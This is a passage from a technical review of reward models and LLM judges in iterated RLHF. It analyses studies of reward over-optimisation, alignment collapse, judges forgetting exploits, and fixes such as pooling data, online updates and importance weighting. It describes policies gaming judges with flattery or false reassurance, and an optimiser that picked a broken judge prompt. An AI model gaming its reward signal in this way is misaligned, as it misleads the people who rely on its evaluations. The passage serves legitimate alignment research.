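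The closest successor to the 2024 meta-judge is the meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs and score the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. If the verifier were rewarded only for correct scores, it could invent flaws in a bad proof. So mathematicians rated its written analyses, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier on those ratings and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

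As the proof generator improved, the researchers retrained the verifier on the generator's new proofs. In the last two rounds, they replaced human labelling with an automatic procedure. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any flaws it reported. A low score stood only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score. The researchers say quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

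The verifier also avoids the problem of shared traits to some extent, because its labels are scores for individual proofs. If every proof skips the same necessary step, experts can give them all low scores, and the verifier can learn to do the same. But it can't learn from these proofs how much higher a proof that included the step would score.

In one comparison of their system with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Shao and colleagues graded every proof with their own final verifier. A judge fitted to one generator could give that generator an advantage. Experts separately graded the system's best competition proofs, including those for the 2024 Putnam exam, which scored 118 out of 120, so the verifier's grades are not the only evidence of the system's ability.

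### Fitting a judge to ten cases

Tuning can fit a judge to a small sample even if its weights never change. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried to make a language model rate software repositories as experts would, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another model analysed the errors and rewrote the judge's instructions. The six main rounds gave these results on 54 repositories:

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
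|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original instructions | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | added reasoning checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

The number of repositories with exact matches began at 25 and stayed within two of that in rounds 2 to 5. Round 6 made the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised the number to 28. That is five more than in round 5, a modest gain on a set of this size. Wahi argues that a model can ignore an instruction about what to value but can't base its reasons on a score it hasn't written yet.

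With one prompt, the judge matched 80 per cent of the labels in a small tuning subset but only 51.9 per cent across all 54 repositories. Wahi describes the subset as ten cases in one place and 15 directories in another. Assuming the subset was part of the 54, the judge matched about 45 per cent of the remaining labels if the subset had ten repositories, or about 41 per cent if it had 15.

Overfitting is a likely cause of the gap, but the labels may also have contributed. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39. If the tuning subset was the 15 that the engineers scored, the repositories outside it had labels from a different source as well as different code.

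### Why agreement can rise on one model's outputs and stall on another's

A judge might always prefer the answer that opens with a question. If exactly one answer in each pair does, the judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which that answer is the better one. If that share rises from 70 to 90 per cent as the policy changes, the judge's accuracy on current outputs rises with it. Its accuracy stays at 50 per cent on another model's outputs, where opening questions are unrelated to quality.

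Retraining can also fit the judge to the policy's quirks by making it rely more on the question while the question is a useful cue. Developers can check for this by adding or removing a quirk while keeping the rest of the answer fixed, and by having the same annotators compare answers from other models.

The study of ageing judges by Singh and colleagues gives some evidence that judges become fitted to their training data. Retraining on stronger models' mathematics answers improved their 24-billion-parameter judge by up to 7.6 percentage points on those answers, compared with 4.3 points for a smaller judge retrained the same way. The larger judge's accuracy also fell the most when it switched from judging the stronger models' answers to judging the weaker models', and from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones.

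But the retrained judges lost little or no accuracy on the weaker models' answers, so most of what they had learned applied to those answers too. One reason may be that both answers in each comparison came from the same model, so habits common to all of that model's answers cancelled out.

The results in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* are harder to interpret because the two sets of test answers had different labelers. The judge's agreement with GPT-4's labels rose on answers from the original Llama model, but its agreement with human rankings did not rise on the other set. The judge may have become fitted to its own model's style, become more like GPT-4 without becoming more like people, or both.

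### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Wahi uses "calibrating a judge" to mean bringing its scores closer to reference scores. In statistics, a judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This statistical sense differs from ranking accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the better answer.

A judge that is 80 per cent confident in each of 100 comparisons and gets 80 right is well calibrated. If all its scores are tripled, every ranking stays the same and it still gets 80 right, but its confidence under the Bradley-Terry model rises to 98.5 per cent. Its average training penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.85.

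An overconfident judge affects the policy even when its rankings are unchanged. If training maximises the judge's score minus a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, tripling the scores has the same effect on the final policy as cutting that multiple to a third. The policy moves further from its starting point, although the judge is no more reliable there.

A judge's scores can also get closer to people's even when it gives every item the same score. In an early prototype, Wahi found that the optimiser had replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software gave every repository a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

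Developers can correct general overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on labelled comparisons. This doesn't change the rankings, and it may not calibrate the judge on other outputs. The judge that detected questions too easily was perfectly calibrated on its ten training comparisons, but gave sound answers a 21 per cent chance of being chosen when annotators would have chosen them 90 per cent of the time.

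## What happens when reward models are retrained over several rounds?

A judge that labels its own training data can pass its mistakes on to the next judge. To see the effect of retraining alone, researchers need correct labels and a policy they can retrain after each update to the judge. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared several versions of such an experiment. Iterated RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback repeated over several rounds.

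### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, it generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled which answer was better. The researchers trained a judge on these preferences, then trained the policy against the judge for 6,000 steps. The judges had 70 million parameters, and some experiments were repeated with 160-million-parameter judges. Every 300 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions and recorded both the judge's scores and the gold scores. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds.

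The KL penalty did little to keep the policy close to the starting policy. Its multiplier was 0.0001, so a KL divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. That divergence is large because, over an answer of the maximum length of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), it makes each token about 2.2 times as probable, on average, as it was under the starting policy.

Policies trained against the round 1 judge fell to negative gold scores beyond a divergence of about 200. Retraining helped a great deal. The most successful version trained each new judge on the comparisons from all rounds so far, and reset the policy to its original weights before training it against that judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

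Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the judge's training data. By round 4, they gave the judge these numbers of comparisons:

| Training data | From round 1 | From round 2 | From round 3 | From round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| latest only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| equal sample | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| everything pooled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

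Pooling gave the best gold scores, with the clearest lead at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The equal sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. But all three did much better than a single round and kept their gold scores positive even at high divergences. The ranking was already the same in round 2.

### Memory or more data?

The advantage of pooling over equal sampling probably comes from having four times as many comparisons, since both datasets contain the same mixture, a quarter from each round. The researchers made five passes through the data in every case, so the pooled judge also trained for four times as many steps. The result therefore doesn't prove that a judge needs data from earlier rounds.

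The other comparison shows the effect of the mixture itself. Replacing 750 of the 1,000 fresh comparisons with older ones slightly improved the results, but the latest-only version had just four seeds because the researchers ran short of computing time. On this evidence, an old comparison was about as useful as a new one.

Fresh samples clearly mattered. The round 1 judge learned from 1,000 comparisons, as did the round 4 judge trained only on the latest data, but the round 4 judge was far harder to over-optimise. The main difference was that its comparisons came from a policy that had already trained against a judge.

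There is no test of a judge trained on 4,000 fresh comparisons. If such a judge did as well as the pooled judge, the old data would have helped only by increasing the amount of training data. The experiment by Bai and colleagues doesn't settle this, because it never tested recent data alone. The amount of data may also matter more in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues than it would for a large developer with far more comparisons.

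Overwriting also could not happen in this experiment. Every judge started from the same base model with a new random output layer, so the round 4 judge's weights held nothing from earlier rounds to overwrite. When trained on only the latest data, that judge resembled the two-weight judge that restarted from zero.

The researchers tested each judge only on the answers that the current policy was producing, not on saved answers from earlier policies. Forgetting is measured with a table of each judge's results on each policy's answers, and these tests fill in only the diagonal. Filling in the rest would have taken fairly little effort, since a gold model could label any answer without human labeling.

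The resets provide some indirect evidence about forgetting. A policy that returns to its original weights each round could find the round 1 exploit again. If the latest-only judge had become as vulnerable to that exploit as the round 1 judge was, the gold score should have collapsed again, but it did not. However, the gold score is an average over 2,000 instructions, which could hide the return of a rare exploit.

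### Comparing distributions of scores

An average can also hide a judge's mistakes on its highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of the judge's scores with the gold model's. They rescaled both sets of scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)]$$

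Here $r$ and $r'$ are two of the judge's scores, $g$ and $g'$ are two gold scores, and $k$ is close to 1 for scores that are close together and close to 0 for scores that are far apart. If the two distributions are identical, the discrepancy is zero.

With pooled data, the discrepancy fell as the policy trained, then rose again at high KL divergences. This happened in every round, most sharply in the first. With only the latest data, the discrepancy stayed low throughout round 4.

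This measure can't detect a forgotten exploit, so that result doesn't show that developers can safely discard old data. The measure compares the two collections of scores without matching them answer by answer. Suppose the gold model scores an honest answer 1 and a false one −1, while the judge scores them −1 and 1. Both collections contain one 1 and one −1, so the discrepancy is zero, even though the judge scores the false answer higher.

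### Keeping the old judges

Developers can also keep the judges from earlier rounds themselves. A judge that learned to detect flattery still gives it lower scores, even if later judges don't. Wolf and colleagues tried combining the judges from all rounds so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters to make a single judge.

These methods would preserve an old correction to different degrees. Suppose four judges all give the woman's accurate answer a score of 1. One judge scores the false reassurance −1, and the other three, which were never trained on it, score it 1.8. The false reassurance still beats the accurate answer if the scores are averaged, because its mean is 1.1, but it loses if each answer is ranked by its lowest score.

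Taking the lowest score also preserves an old judge's mistakes. If an early judge wrongly gives a worked-out budget −1, no later judge can raise the result. Comparisons fix only the differences between one judge's scores, so developers need to put the judges on a common scale before taking the lowest score. Otherwise the judge whose scores happen to run lowest may determine every result.

With 70-million-parameter judges, neither the mean score nor averaged parameters clearly improved on the latest judge alone. Larger judges benefited much more. At 160 million parameters, by round 4, both the mean and the lowest score came close to the results of pooling the data. Running several judges takes more time and memory at every step of policy training, but a judge with averaged parameters takes no more than a single judge.

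None of this shows whether the old judges helped because they retained what later judges had forgotten. Averaging several imperfect judges can also help because their random errors differ and partly cancel. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing an ensemble of judges from different rounds with an equally large ensemble trained on the latest data. They would need to test both on old exploits.

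### Where the policy starts

Wolf and colleagues found that resetting the policy to its original weights between rounds was more reliable than continuing from the latest policy or starting from weights partway between the last round's starting point and its result.

When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in round 2, and its mean gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Policies that started afresh, with judges trained in the same way on equal samples, improved every round. The researchers attribute the failure to long training, which had reduced the policy's variety and left it few alternatives to explore. The halfway method improved steadily, especially with the larger judge, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

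Poor answers after several rounds are weak evidence that a judge has forgotten something, because the new judge may be good while the policy is stuck. Developers can check by training a fresh policy against the same judge and seeing whether its answers are better. However, starting afresh discards the previous round's progress and limits how far the policy can improve.

### A judge that has stopped changing

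A judge might stop changing after enough rounds of retraining. Wolf and colleagues connect this possibility to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later tested on. A judge is performatively stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged.

Earlier theory guarantees that repeated retraining will reach a unique stable model if two conditions hold. The training loss must be smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in its data. Reinforcement learning generally violates the second condition, because a slight change in a judge's scores can lead the policy to give quite different answers.

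Even a stable judge may be wrong. The two-weight judge was stable after its sixth round, but it still overrated the falsehood.

### How a policy steers its next judge

A policy's answers become the next judge's training data, so training the policy also shapes that judge. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this influence as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first and the judge responds by fitting the policy's answers.

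When training makes the policy slightly more likely to give a certain answer, more copies of that answer enter the judge's training data. Fitting them shifts the judge's parameters a little, which also changes the scores of other answers, including many that the policy often gives. Ordinary policy training ignores this effect and treats the current judge as fixed.

Gauthier and colleagues calculate that, if training took the chain into account, the policy would maximise the judge's score for an answer plus a steering term. The term is positive if giving the answer more often would lead the next judge to score the policy's answers higher overall, and negative if it would lead to lower scores.

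The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large judge, so they simplify it to an answer's effect on its own future score. For a judge trained by squared error, the simplified term is

$$-\gamma\,(r(y) - U(y))\,\lVert \nabla r(y) \rVert^2$$

where $r(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$, $U(y)$ is the answer's true value, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how strongly the score depends on the judge's parameters.

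In the two-weight example, the judge scored the falsehood 1.8 after round 2, though its true value was −1, so the error was 2.8. The last factor is the sum of the squared features, $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the correction is −1.4 and the falsehood's total drops to 0.4. The accurate answer has no error and keeps its score of 1, so the policy would now prefer it. One retraining step of size 0.1 on the falsehood would also have lowered its score by 1.4, but the correction applies this drop before the policy has produced the answer.

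This works only if the labels are right. Suppose the judge gives a flattering answer a score of 1, and annotators who enjoy flattery give it a 2. The same formula and features now add 0.5 points to the judge's score. A policy trained on the updated judge would move faster towards answers that annotators overrate.

### Does retraining reinforce the judge's errors?

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of ordinary training. In their account, the policy exploits the judge's blind spots by producing poor answers that the judge rates highly, and feedback on those answers reinforces the judge's errors. Alignment collapse is a separate idea from model collapse.

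That last claim doesn't fit the labels in their setup. Their simplified judge is trained to match the true value of each answer the policy produces. If the judge scores an answer 8 but its true value is 2, a small training step on that answer lowers the score. Training on labels that are always correct can't teach the judge to score the exploited answer even higher.

An appendix to the paper describes a more plausible scenario, in which the judge may well correct its error, but by then the policy has moved on to answers the judge hasn't learned to score. The problems then come from new errors, or from old ones that nobody has sampled. Training on correct labels can also make a judge forget, as happened with the two-weight judge.

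A mathematical example from Gauthier and colleagues shows how an error can survive any amount of correct feedback. The judge scores an answer $y$ as a weighted sum of its features, $w \cdot y$. The policy maximises this score minus a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert y \rVert^2$ for extreme answers, so its best answer is $w/c$, which points in the same direction as the judge's weights. Without weight decay, retraining on that answer changes the weights to

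$$w_{\text{new}} = \left(1 + \frac{\eta}{c}\,\big(U(y) - w \cdot y\big)\right) w$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The update multiplies every weight by the same number. If the judge starts with weights of (1, 0.5) and the second feature is worthless, it will go on giving that feature half as much credit as the first, however many rounds it trains for.

When this process settles, the judge scores the policy's answer exactly right but is still wrong about what makes an answer good, and the policy produces a worse answer than it could. The comparisons that would reveal the mistake never appear, because every answer the policy gives has the two features in the same proportion. This is the same problem of shared traits, even though each answer gets its own correct score.

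### Short buffers and full histories

The study's most useful evidence about memory comes from two small tests in an appendix. The "answers" were points in a ten-dimensional space, and their true value rose to a peak of 10 at one target point. The judge was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy trained for 15 steps, five new answers with correct values were added to the judge's training data, and the judge continued training from its existing weights. This judge could therefore overwrite what it had learned, unlike those of Wolf and colleagues.

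Gauthier and colleagues normally trained the judge on the 50 most recent answers, and the policy ended far from the target. They then varied the size of this buffer, with five random seeds for each size. Buffers of 1, 50 and 500 answers did not consistently prevent the collapse. When the judge trained on the full history, the policy came close to the best possible value.

At five answers a round, even the buffer of 500 covered only the most recent 100 of 4,000 rounds, while the full history grew to 20,000 answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about a small buffer that replaces old examples at random, like the one Shrivastava and colleagues used. The full history also contained both more data and older data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The pooled runs of Wolf and colleagues have the same problem.

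In the other test, they kept the buffer at 50 and enlarged the judge to 256 units in each layer, which largely eliminated the collapse. They conclude that collapse is especially likely when a judge is too small to represent true quality. But size can't have been the whole problem, because the small judge guided the policy close to the target when it had the full history and failed when it trained on a narrow window of recent answers. The larger judge may have done better with the same window because new training disturbed its other scores less, though the experiment doesn't test this.

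Both tests measured the true value of the policy's answers rather than the judge's accuracy on old answers. Still, of all these experiments, they come closest to showing that discarding data can lead to renewed exploitation.

### A small test with a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also tried their correction on a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. Ordinary training picked the answer the judge scored highest, while the corrected versions added a steering term to each score and picked the answer with the highest total. The policy then learned to reproduce the chosen answer, and the judge trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. The judge's training changed only its final layer.

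The correction had two versions. One used true preferences to find the judge's error on all eight answers. Developers would rarely have those preferences, so the other version estimated the error from the judge's latest update. If that update had lowered an answer's score relative to the reference, this second version treated the answer as still overrated.

After training, another language model compared the policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

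| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correction with true preferences, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| estimated correction, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The correction did better partly with the help of extra information, since it used the true preference for every candidate, while ordinary training learned it only for the answer it had picked. The researchers also used an unusual measure of true quality, the probability that a frozen copy of the original Llama model assigned to the text. Because the policy had started from the same model, part of the benefit may have come from keeping it close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. Some of the winning answers were refusals. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the ordinary policy said 2 per cent, and the policy corrected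 with true preferences declined to answer.

The estimated correction is the fairer comparison, but its advantage is slight. The researchers tested only whether it won more often, which gave a p-value of 0.029. Testing for a difference in either direction doubles this to 0.057. They also trained each version with only one random seed, so another run might give a different result.

The experiment tests a change to the policy's training, not whether the judge forgets. All three methods trained the judge on its current examples in the same way, and nobody tested it on old failures.

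Forgetting could cause the estimated correction to make errors worse. The method assumes that a change in the judge's score moves it closer to the truth. This was usually right in the Llama run, where the estimated error had the correct sign for 93 per cent of the answers. But drift can also move the judge away from the truth. Between rounds 1 and 2, forgetting raised the two-weight judge's score for the falsehood from −1 to 1.8. The simplest form of the correction, with $\gamma = 0.1$, would add 0.28 to that score and only 0.14 to the accurate answer's, widening the falsehood's lead from 0.8 to 0.94.

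### Updating the judge at every step

Waiting until the end of a round to retrain the judge gives the policy time to exploit it. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead updated the judge at every training step, using mathematics problems. Their judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, read a problem, its correct final answer and a proposed solution, and estimated whether the solution was right.

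At each step the policy wrote 16 solutions to every problem in the batch, and training made those the judge scored higher more likely. The researchers updated the judge with the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair of solutions, one right and one wrong. A simple checking program picked a solution with the correct final answer. A helper model then rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the program confirmed that the new answer was wrong.

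In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions the program accepted were correct (96 per cent), which made it a reliable source of positive examples. It was a strict grader for the policy, however, and rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't parse answers in an unexpected format.

Hong and colleagues trained two small models with different rewards. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, came out as follows:

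| Reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| checking program alone | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| frozen judge | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| judge updated at every step | 58.05% | 34.88% |

The paper's training graph shows the frozen judge failing around step 120, when accuracy dropped from 58 per cent to below 52 while the judge's average score shot up to nearly 1, the maximum. With the updated judge, scores stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05 per cent. The table gives the frozen judge's run only 29.70 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain why this is so much lower than the fall it describes. The paper's printed average for that run over five tests, 38.91 per cent, is wrong, since the five scores average about 29.2.

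On either figure, updating the judge prevented a serious collapse. The updated judge had a much smaller advantage over the checking program, which no policy had exploited. For Qwen, the gain was half a percentage point, or two or three problems in 500.

Unlike in ordinary retraining, the wrong solutions came from the helper model, so the judge did not train directly on the policy's own wrong answers, including any that had fooled it. Hong and colleagues argue that the updates closed off exploits as the policy found them. Continued training on right and wrong answers may also have kept the judge accurate in general, or its scores may have changed too quickly for the policy to settle on one exploit.

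To check whether constant updating damaged the judge, Hong and colleagues also tested it throughout training on VerifyBench, a fixed set of solutions with known labels. Its accuracy stayed around 89.7 per cent and varied by less than half a point. This is good evidence that many updates don't necessarily reduce a judge's general skill. Neither of the other two studies tested its judges on a fixed set of answers like this.

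The VerifyBench result is weaker evidence about particular exploits. The benchmark's mathematics part has about 1,100 solutions, so half a point is five or six of them, enough to hide a reversal on a rare kind of error. The benchmark also wasn't built from this policy's solutions that fooled the judge, which a judge that has forgotten earlier training would be most likely to get wrong. A more direct check would have been to save the solutions that fooled the frozen judge around step 120 and test the updated judge on them at the end.

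Mathematics also makes the judge's task unusually stable, because the same rule applies to old and new solutions. The judge was also given the correct answer. Advice for the woman deciding whether to invest in her brother's restaurant has no such rule or correct answer. No program can pick out good advice with 96 per cent precision, and people can't label new comparisons at every training step. A helper model could rewrite good advice to make it worse, but somebody would have to confirm that it was worse.

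## Does a judge need to remember old failures?

Policy training uses the judge's scores only for answers that the policy writes. If the policy never flatters anyone, the judge can be badly wrong about flattery without affecting training. Testing a judge on old exploits may then measure a skill that no longer matters, and training it to keep recognizing them may use capacity that it needs to score current answers.

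### Why a small judge might specialise

Suppose answers to the woman with savings differ only in how many warnings they contain. Each warning up to the fifth helps her, but any more make the important ones harder to notice, so an answer with $c$ warnings is worth $25 - (c-5)^2$. The judge can only fit a straight line to the ratings, which it does by minimizing squared error, so it can't represent the peak at five. The early policy gave zero to four warnings, and the current one gives six to ten.

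| Judge trained on | Score for $c$ warnings | Effect of one more warning |
|---|---|---|
| early answers | $2 + 6c$ | +6 |
| current answers | $62 - 6c$ | −6 |
| both | 14 | 0 |

The judge trained on both sets gives every answer the same score, so the policy learns nothing from it. The judge trained on current answers correctly steers the policy towards fewer warnings. It gives an answer with no warnings a score of 62 when the true value is 0, but the current policy doesn't write such answers. The developers still have to stop and retrain in time, because the same line would eventually lead the policy past five warnings to none.

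*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a general argument for forgetting of this kind. It rates a learner by its average future performance, given a limit on how much information the learner can hold. The error in predicting the next label $Y_{t+1}$ that comes from forgetting $k$ steps earlier is

$$I(Y_{t+1};\, U_{t-k-1} \mid U_{t-k},\, H_{t-k:t})$$

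$U_{t-k-1}$ and $U_{t-k}$ are the learner's memory before and after that step, and $H_{t-k:t}$ is everything it has observed from that step onwards. The expression measures how much the older memory would still add to the prediction. It is zero if the lost information has no further use, or if later observations supply it again.

The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with scrambled pixels and labels. Every second task reused the first scramble, and the others each used a new one. A network that stored up to a million examples and one that stored only 1,000 had similar average accuracy, although the second forgot the scrambles that never returned. The researchers reset another network after every task, erasing both its weights and its stored examples. When tasks lasted 20,000 steps, it did only slightly worse than a network that kept everything, because it quickly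 relearned the recurring scramble. The gap was larger when tasks lasted 2,000 steps. When the researchers shrank the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10, erasing everything worked better than keeping it.

*Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) observes that researchers have paid little attention to how a limited learner should allocate its memory, and derives the best allocation for one simple prediction problem.

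A judge's verdicts affect what the policy writes next, so an exploit may recur because the judge has forgotten it. The digit experiments lacked this feedback, since the network's answers did not affect which task came next.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Developers can specialise a judge without new labels by importance weighting, which makes old comparisons count more if the current policy is likely to produce them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a comparison between answers A and B the weight

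$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(B)}{\pi_0(A)\,\pi_0(B)}$$

The method works in stages and weights each comparison by how likely the current policy is to write both responses, relative to the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison counts six times. The chance of the prompt and the chance that people prefer A are the same for both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio.

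1. The developers sample pairs of answers from the starting policy, collect labels and train a judge with equal weights.
2. They train the policy against this judge on 100,000 samples.
3. They compute how likely the new policy is to produce each old pair, and retrain the judge on the same comparisons, multiplying each one's penalty by its weight.
4. They continue training the policy against the new judge. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the start of the stage, where the new judge should be accurate.

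The developers can then repeat steps 3 and 4. They must know the starting policy's probability for every stored answer, and they may not know it if the answers came from several models or from people.

Weighting also makes the judge depend on fewer comparisons. Effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of comparisons. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9, it is $12^2/84$, or about 1.7, so the four comparisons count for less than two equally weighted ones. If an annotator mislabelled the comparison with a weight of 9, that label would outweigh the other three combined.

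The loss grows quickly as the policy moves. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that accurate estimates generally need about $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the one that supplied the samples. A comparison contains two answers, so $D$ is twice the policy's KL divergence. The number of comparisons needed is therefore about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) at a policy divergence of 5 and about 485 million ($e^{20}$) at a divergence of 10.

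Even that is only a rule of thumb. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the full theorem for estimating an event's probability. With $e^{D+t}$ samples, the average relative error is at most $e^{-t/4}$ plus a term that is small only if very large weights are rare. Reducing $e^{-t/4}$ to 0.1 takes 10,000 times $e^D$ samples.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes two remedies, taking more samples or bringing the two distributions closer together by tempering. Ackermann and colleagues adjust the weights in a similar way, raising each one to the power 0.001. They also compare the current policy with a mixture of 90% starting policy and 10% current policy, which limits the ratio to 10.

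These adjustments almost remove the weighting. No comparison can get a weight above $10^{0.001}$, about 1.002, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.9. The effective sample size in the example returns to nearly 4, but the judge trains on almost the same mixture as it would without weighting. The researchers describe the exponent as roughly averaging the ratio over an answer's 106 tokens, but that average would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009.

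### Do the weights explain the gains?

The main experiments used 278,496 pairs of answers, labelled by a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following short chatbot instructions. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The top row averages three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run.

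| Policy and task | Before training against a judge | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
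| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for the chatbot. They also appeared when the language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and evaluator, with a rise from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent after three stages. The increase in training time was modest. With the smallest policy, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary training.

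The weights may have contributed little to these gains. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training won 59.6 per cent of comparisons. Keeping the original judge and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5 per cent. The full method reached 68.6 per cent with two stages and 71.7 per cent with three. The new reference point could therefore account for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with two stages.

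Ackermann and colleagues did not try retraining the judge with equal weights. Retraining alone could help, because a policy learns to exploit the accidental errors of one judge, and a newly trained judge may make different ones. Stronger weighting brought no consistent benefit. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 per cent.

The case for full weighting rests more on a toy problem, in which the "answers" were points on a plane and the judge had only four hidden units. A judge this small can't be accurate everywhere, so it matters where its errors fall. As the policy moved, the judge became less accurate around it. Retraining with full weighting restored the judge's accuracy there, and the policy came close to the best possible result in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

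Larger networks may not face that choice. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weights influenced the networks early in training but had little effect after 1,000 passes through the data. A network that classifies every training example correctly has no mistakes that it could reduce by making others. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of this result.

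L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of importance weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same when it repeated the image experiment. Importance weights could still affect reward models, which often make only a few passes through their data and can't fit every label because annotators disagree too often. But a judge with room for both old and new cases, as the last of the Meta judges seemed to have, has less need to specialise.

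### Adapting a judge to unlabelled answers

Reweighting old comparisons can't add information they lack. A method called DIAL instead uses the policy's current answers, without needing labels for them.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses labelled comparisons from one source and unlabelled answers from another. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called its representation. A scoring layer learns from the labelled comparisons, while a critic learns to tell the two sources apart. The language model learns to make the two sources' representations indistinguishable, so that the scoring layer can also work on the unlabelled answers.

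The paper gives a bound on the judge's error on those answers:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1$$

$K$ limits how sharply the judge's score can change between similar answers, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. The proof also seems to assume that people's preferences change little between similar answers. This may not hold, since telling the woman that her money is safe and telling her that it is not safe differ by only one word, yet people may strongly prefer one answer to the other.

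DIAL improved accuracy in several kinds of transfer. For a judge trained on English comparisons, average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations rose from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent. With ten labelled safety comparisons, accuracy rose from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent.

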